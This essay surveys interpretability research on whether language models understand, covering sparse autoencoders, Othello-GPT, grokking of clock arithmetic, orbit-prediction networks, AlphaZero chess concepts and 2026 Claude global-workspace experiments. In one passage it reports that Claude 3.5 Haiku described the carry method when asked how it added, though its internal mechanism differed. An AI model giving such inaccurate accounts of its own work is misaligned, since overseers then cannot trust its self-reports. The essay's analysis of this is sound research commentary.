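Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for bridges. Activity of (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 in that direction, so the layer strongly represents a bridge. Activity of (4, −3) scores zero. Real layers have thousands of neurons and seem to represent even more features than neurons, using directions that overlap slightly. A single neuron then contributes to many features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

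To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a much larger set of units, with a penalty for using more than a few at once. Each unit then often responds to one recognizable thing.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, which suggested that it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it had none, as it had before.

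This shows that the feature can control what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use, because ten times the maximum is far outside the range in which the model learned to work. The responses to different languages and to pictures are better evidence that the feature represents a concept, because they show that the model treats very different inputs as the same thing. Other features are similarly broad. One for eyes responds to descriptions of eyes, the colon in a typed smiley face, and code that draws an eye.

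Sparse autoencoders can also give misleading results. In 2025 researchers found that the method could produce interpretable features from untrained networks with random weights. A sensible label for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a model has the concept.

### Facts about the world: Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model that Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained on lists of moves from Othello games, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it a board or the rules. A legal move in Othello traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the colour of the disc on a square depends on much of the game so far.

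The model learned to suggest moves that were almost always legal, even in games from an opening that the researchers had left out of its training. About a quarter of all possible games start with that opening. Memorization can't explain the model's success in those games, but it might still have relied on rough patterns in the lists of moves.

To find out whether the network was keeping track of the board, the researchers used probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Simple probes did poorly at identifying whether each square was black, white or empty, but more complicated ones made errors on as few as 1.7% of squares. This didn't prove that the network was tracking the board, because a complicated probe might compute some of the board itself from traces of the moves.

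Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A simple probe only checks whether a weighted sum of the network's activity is high enough. Suppose the network separately records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. The disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum of those two records can compute this either-or condition, which would explain why the first simple probes failed.

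Both teams also altered the network's record of the board. When they changed the recorded colour of a disc or erased a disc, the model suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Since changing the record changed the moves, the model was using it to choose them, and it did so correctly for positions that had not occurred in the game.

This result has limits. The board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the list of moves determines the state of every square. Near the end of a game, the model also seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were enough. Later work found many narrow rules in the network, including one that updated certain squares only after a move to A4.

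### Principles: addition on a clock

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 positions. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 113 too many for the answer to stay on the clock, so the answer is 13. The training data contained examples from the addition table but no rule.

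The model first memorized the training examples, soon getting every one right while doing badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its score on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In this experiment, grokking happened only when training also penalized large connection strengths. The penalty favoured a compact method over a long list of stored answers.

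Nanda's team worked out the method from the network's internal settings. The network treats each number as an angle and adds two angles with the standard identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

An ordinary clock makes the numbers easier to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270 degrees, and about −0.87 and 0.5 for 150 degrees. The identities give

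cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of 2 o'clock, which is the right answer to 9 + 5 on a clock. The method never has to subtract 12, because angles repeat after a full circle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the 113-position clock score about 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation with angles that go around the circle at different speeds, and adds the scores. The table shows how this would work for 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, with angles at normal speed and at five times that speed.

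| Possible answer | Score at normal speed | Score at five times the speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At normal speed, 3 o'clock is only 0.13 behind the right answer. With both speeds, every wrong answer is at least 1 behind. The network in the experiment used five speeds.

The researchers also watched the network move from memorized answers to the general method, which used trigonometry. At various points in training, they disabled the parts that did the trigonometry to see how well the network performed without them, then disabled everything else to test those parts alone. The general method had formed while memorized answers were still interfering with it, so for a while the test scores understated what the network had learned.

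This is the clearest case of internal evidence separating a memorized answer from a computed one. The network resembled Block's lookup table at first but had a rule by the end. Whether it understood modular addition is less clear. It could apply the rule to new pairs of numbers, but it couldn't explain the rule or say what would change on a clock with 114 positions. Unlike a pocket calculator, it had found its rule from examples. That is impressive, but it doesn't give the network the other abilities on Hills's list.

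### Patchworks of partial rules

Large language models rarely use a single method for a task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, several mechanisms work at the same time. One estimates that the sum is about 92. Another calculates that the sum must end in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. A third mechanism supports that answer by calculating the last two digits. When the researchers who traced this calculation asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

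The rule about last digits is general enough to apply to 1,036 + 559, so the calculation, though a patchwork, isn't a list of memorized sums. Claude's explanation is more worrying because it doesn't describe what the network did, even though it is a correct account of how to add and would satisfy an examiner.

Some patchworks produce errors. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, short arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Models contained a mechanism that followed the logical form, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements sounded plausible. These could overwhelm the first, so a model with a method that would give the right answer sometimes still got it wrong. For example, the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than a valid one about apples being edible fruits.

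In 2025 Merullo and colleagues also separated memorization from reasoning in language models by removing the connection strengths that mattered for only a few kinds of input. The models became much worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but they largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given. This result is hard to explain if a model only recites, but it also confirms that recitation accounts for some of its successes.

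The orbit experiment is a stronger challenge to claims about principled understanding. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and his colleagues described it in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to

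m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's, and they got different formulas from different samples of solar systems.

A network can therefore make excellent predictions without having found the principle that explains them. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, though Kepler's laws were at least the same for every planet. The experiment is limited evidence about language models because this network was small and had learned only about orbits. It also shows how the network behaved after further training, which is less direct evidence than identifying the mechanism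 it used.

Vafa's team ran a similar test with Othello. After further training, networks that had learned from game records often predicted a board that was wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real one. This result and the success of the probes on Othello-GPT can both hold, because the two tests measure different things. A probe shows what information researchers can read from a network, while further training shows what the network relies on when it learns a related task. A network may contain a full record of the board and still rely mostly on which moves are legal.

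### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In the studies described so far, the researchers already knew the concept or rule they were looking for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and her colleagues instead looked for chess concepts that people did not have. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then choose better moves in new positions. They also used game records to select directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play.

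Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

If the directions had been accidental patterns in one network, examples of them should not have helped people with new positions. The experiment is therefore some evidence that AlphaZero's network had learned something general about chess. But it had only four participants and no comparison group, and the participants may have improved partly by getting used to AlphaZero's style. KataGo, which also learned by playing against itself, shows that a program can have sophisticated concepts and still misjudge a ring of stones.

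### The dispute over unfamiliar methods

The network adds the hours on a clock by multiplying sines and cosines, which is not how people learn to do it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method of addition is competent at addition, however strange the method, but a model that relies on a giant table of sums is not. Some people would deny that the network can really add because its method is so unlike ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantial difference from human methods as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model performs as well as people do.

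They consider the objection that human thinking is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and because models learn from human text. They accept human thinking as a starting point, but not as a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included the physical material that produces it in people, computers would be excluded by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate.

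This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a method only for being unlike ours. It doesn't answer the complaint that a patchwork fails to generalize, because we would make the same complaint about a person. Claude's method of addition is unfamiliar but works for a wide range of sums, whereas the law that the network trained on orbits seems to follow changes from one sample of solar systems to another. We would doubt that a physics student understood gravity if the law they used changed in this way.

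Beckmann and Queloz think that language models have some mechanisms that deserve to be called understanding, but that these work alongside memorized fragments and crude shortcuts in a "motley mix". People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. So they would trust a model less than a person who gave the same answers.

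Other critics doubt that a feature represents anything, because any system that predicts its data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data. The noise of a computer's fan may correlate with how hard a calculation is, but the computer doesn't use the noise to calculate. Similarly, a scientist could identify jet streams in a climate model's output, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Millière and Rathkopf accept part of this criticism and warn that a feature researchers find in a large network may contribute little to what the network does.

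Causal tests answer part of this objection. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes such interventions as a way to go beyond detecting information in a network. In the most convincing tests, researchers predict a particular new answer. Damaging almost any part of a network might make its answers worse, but changing one disc in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board made particular moves legal, and the model then suggested them. This is hard to explain unless the network was using that record to represent the board.

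None of this would answer a critic like Searle, because an intervention shows only what an internal state does. But for someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities, what the state does is the relevant evidence.

### Frontier models in 2026

Much of the best evidence comes from small networks, so it matters whether similar tests work on large ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several Claude models. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later. To find them, they measured how small changes in a layer's activity affected the model's later output, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out patterns linked to a word in general, rather than those that happen to produce it in one sentence.

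In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for it appeared partway through the network. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the model had memorized "8" as the response to that question, replacing the pattern should not have changed the answer.

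The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step questions. When they replaced the unspoken middle step, the model gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also considered whether the pattern for "spider" might already contain the number 8, in which case replacing the spider and replacing the number should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. Replacing the middle step took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

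Longer calculations showed the same order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another as the calculation passed through Opus 4.5, but the model output only 49.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses France to show that one pattern can serve many purposes. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to those for China. In the full results, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. They worked well for countries and badly for numbers. A failure may mean that the model doesn't use a shared concept for that question, or that the researchers have not found the right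 pattern.

Another experiment distinguished practised skills from reasoning. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed the most active patterns of this kind throughout a text, the model's multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts.

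Fluency and reasoning therefore depend on partly different mechanisms in these models, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other. The results are also strong evidence that the models do more than retrieve stored answers. In these tests, the models identified something the question had not named and used it to reach an answer. When researchers changed it, the answer often changed to match. This is close to what epistemologists mean by grasping a connection, at least for simple facts about animals and countries. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

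Such methods still explain only a small part of what large models do. The word-linked patterns accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the models' internal activity. That figure doesn't measure how much of the models' behaviour researchers can explain, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that current methods explain "only a fraction of model behaviour" and reports that the more detailed methods are hard to apply to the largest models. Training one kind of tool for a model with nine billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialized chips.

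Because researchers have examined so little of each model, finding a mechanism is stronger evidence than failing to find one. A successful causal test can show that a model computed a particular answer. If researchers look for a general method and don't find one, the model may still have one in a part they haven't examined, or in a form their tools can't detect. Many tools also rely on a simpler stand-in for the original network, which may give the same outputs by a different method.

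A detailed explanation can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes addition on a clock. In 2023 one team explained the method these networks had learned. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third team then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader explanation that covered the two earlier ones.
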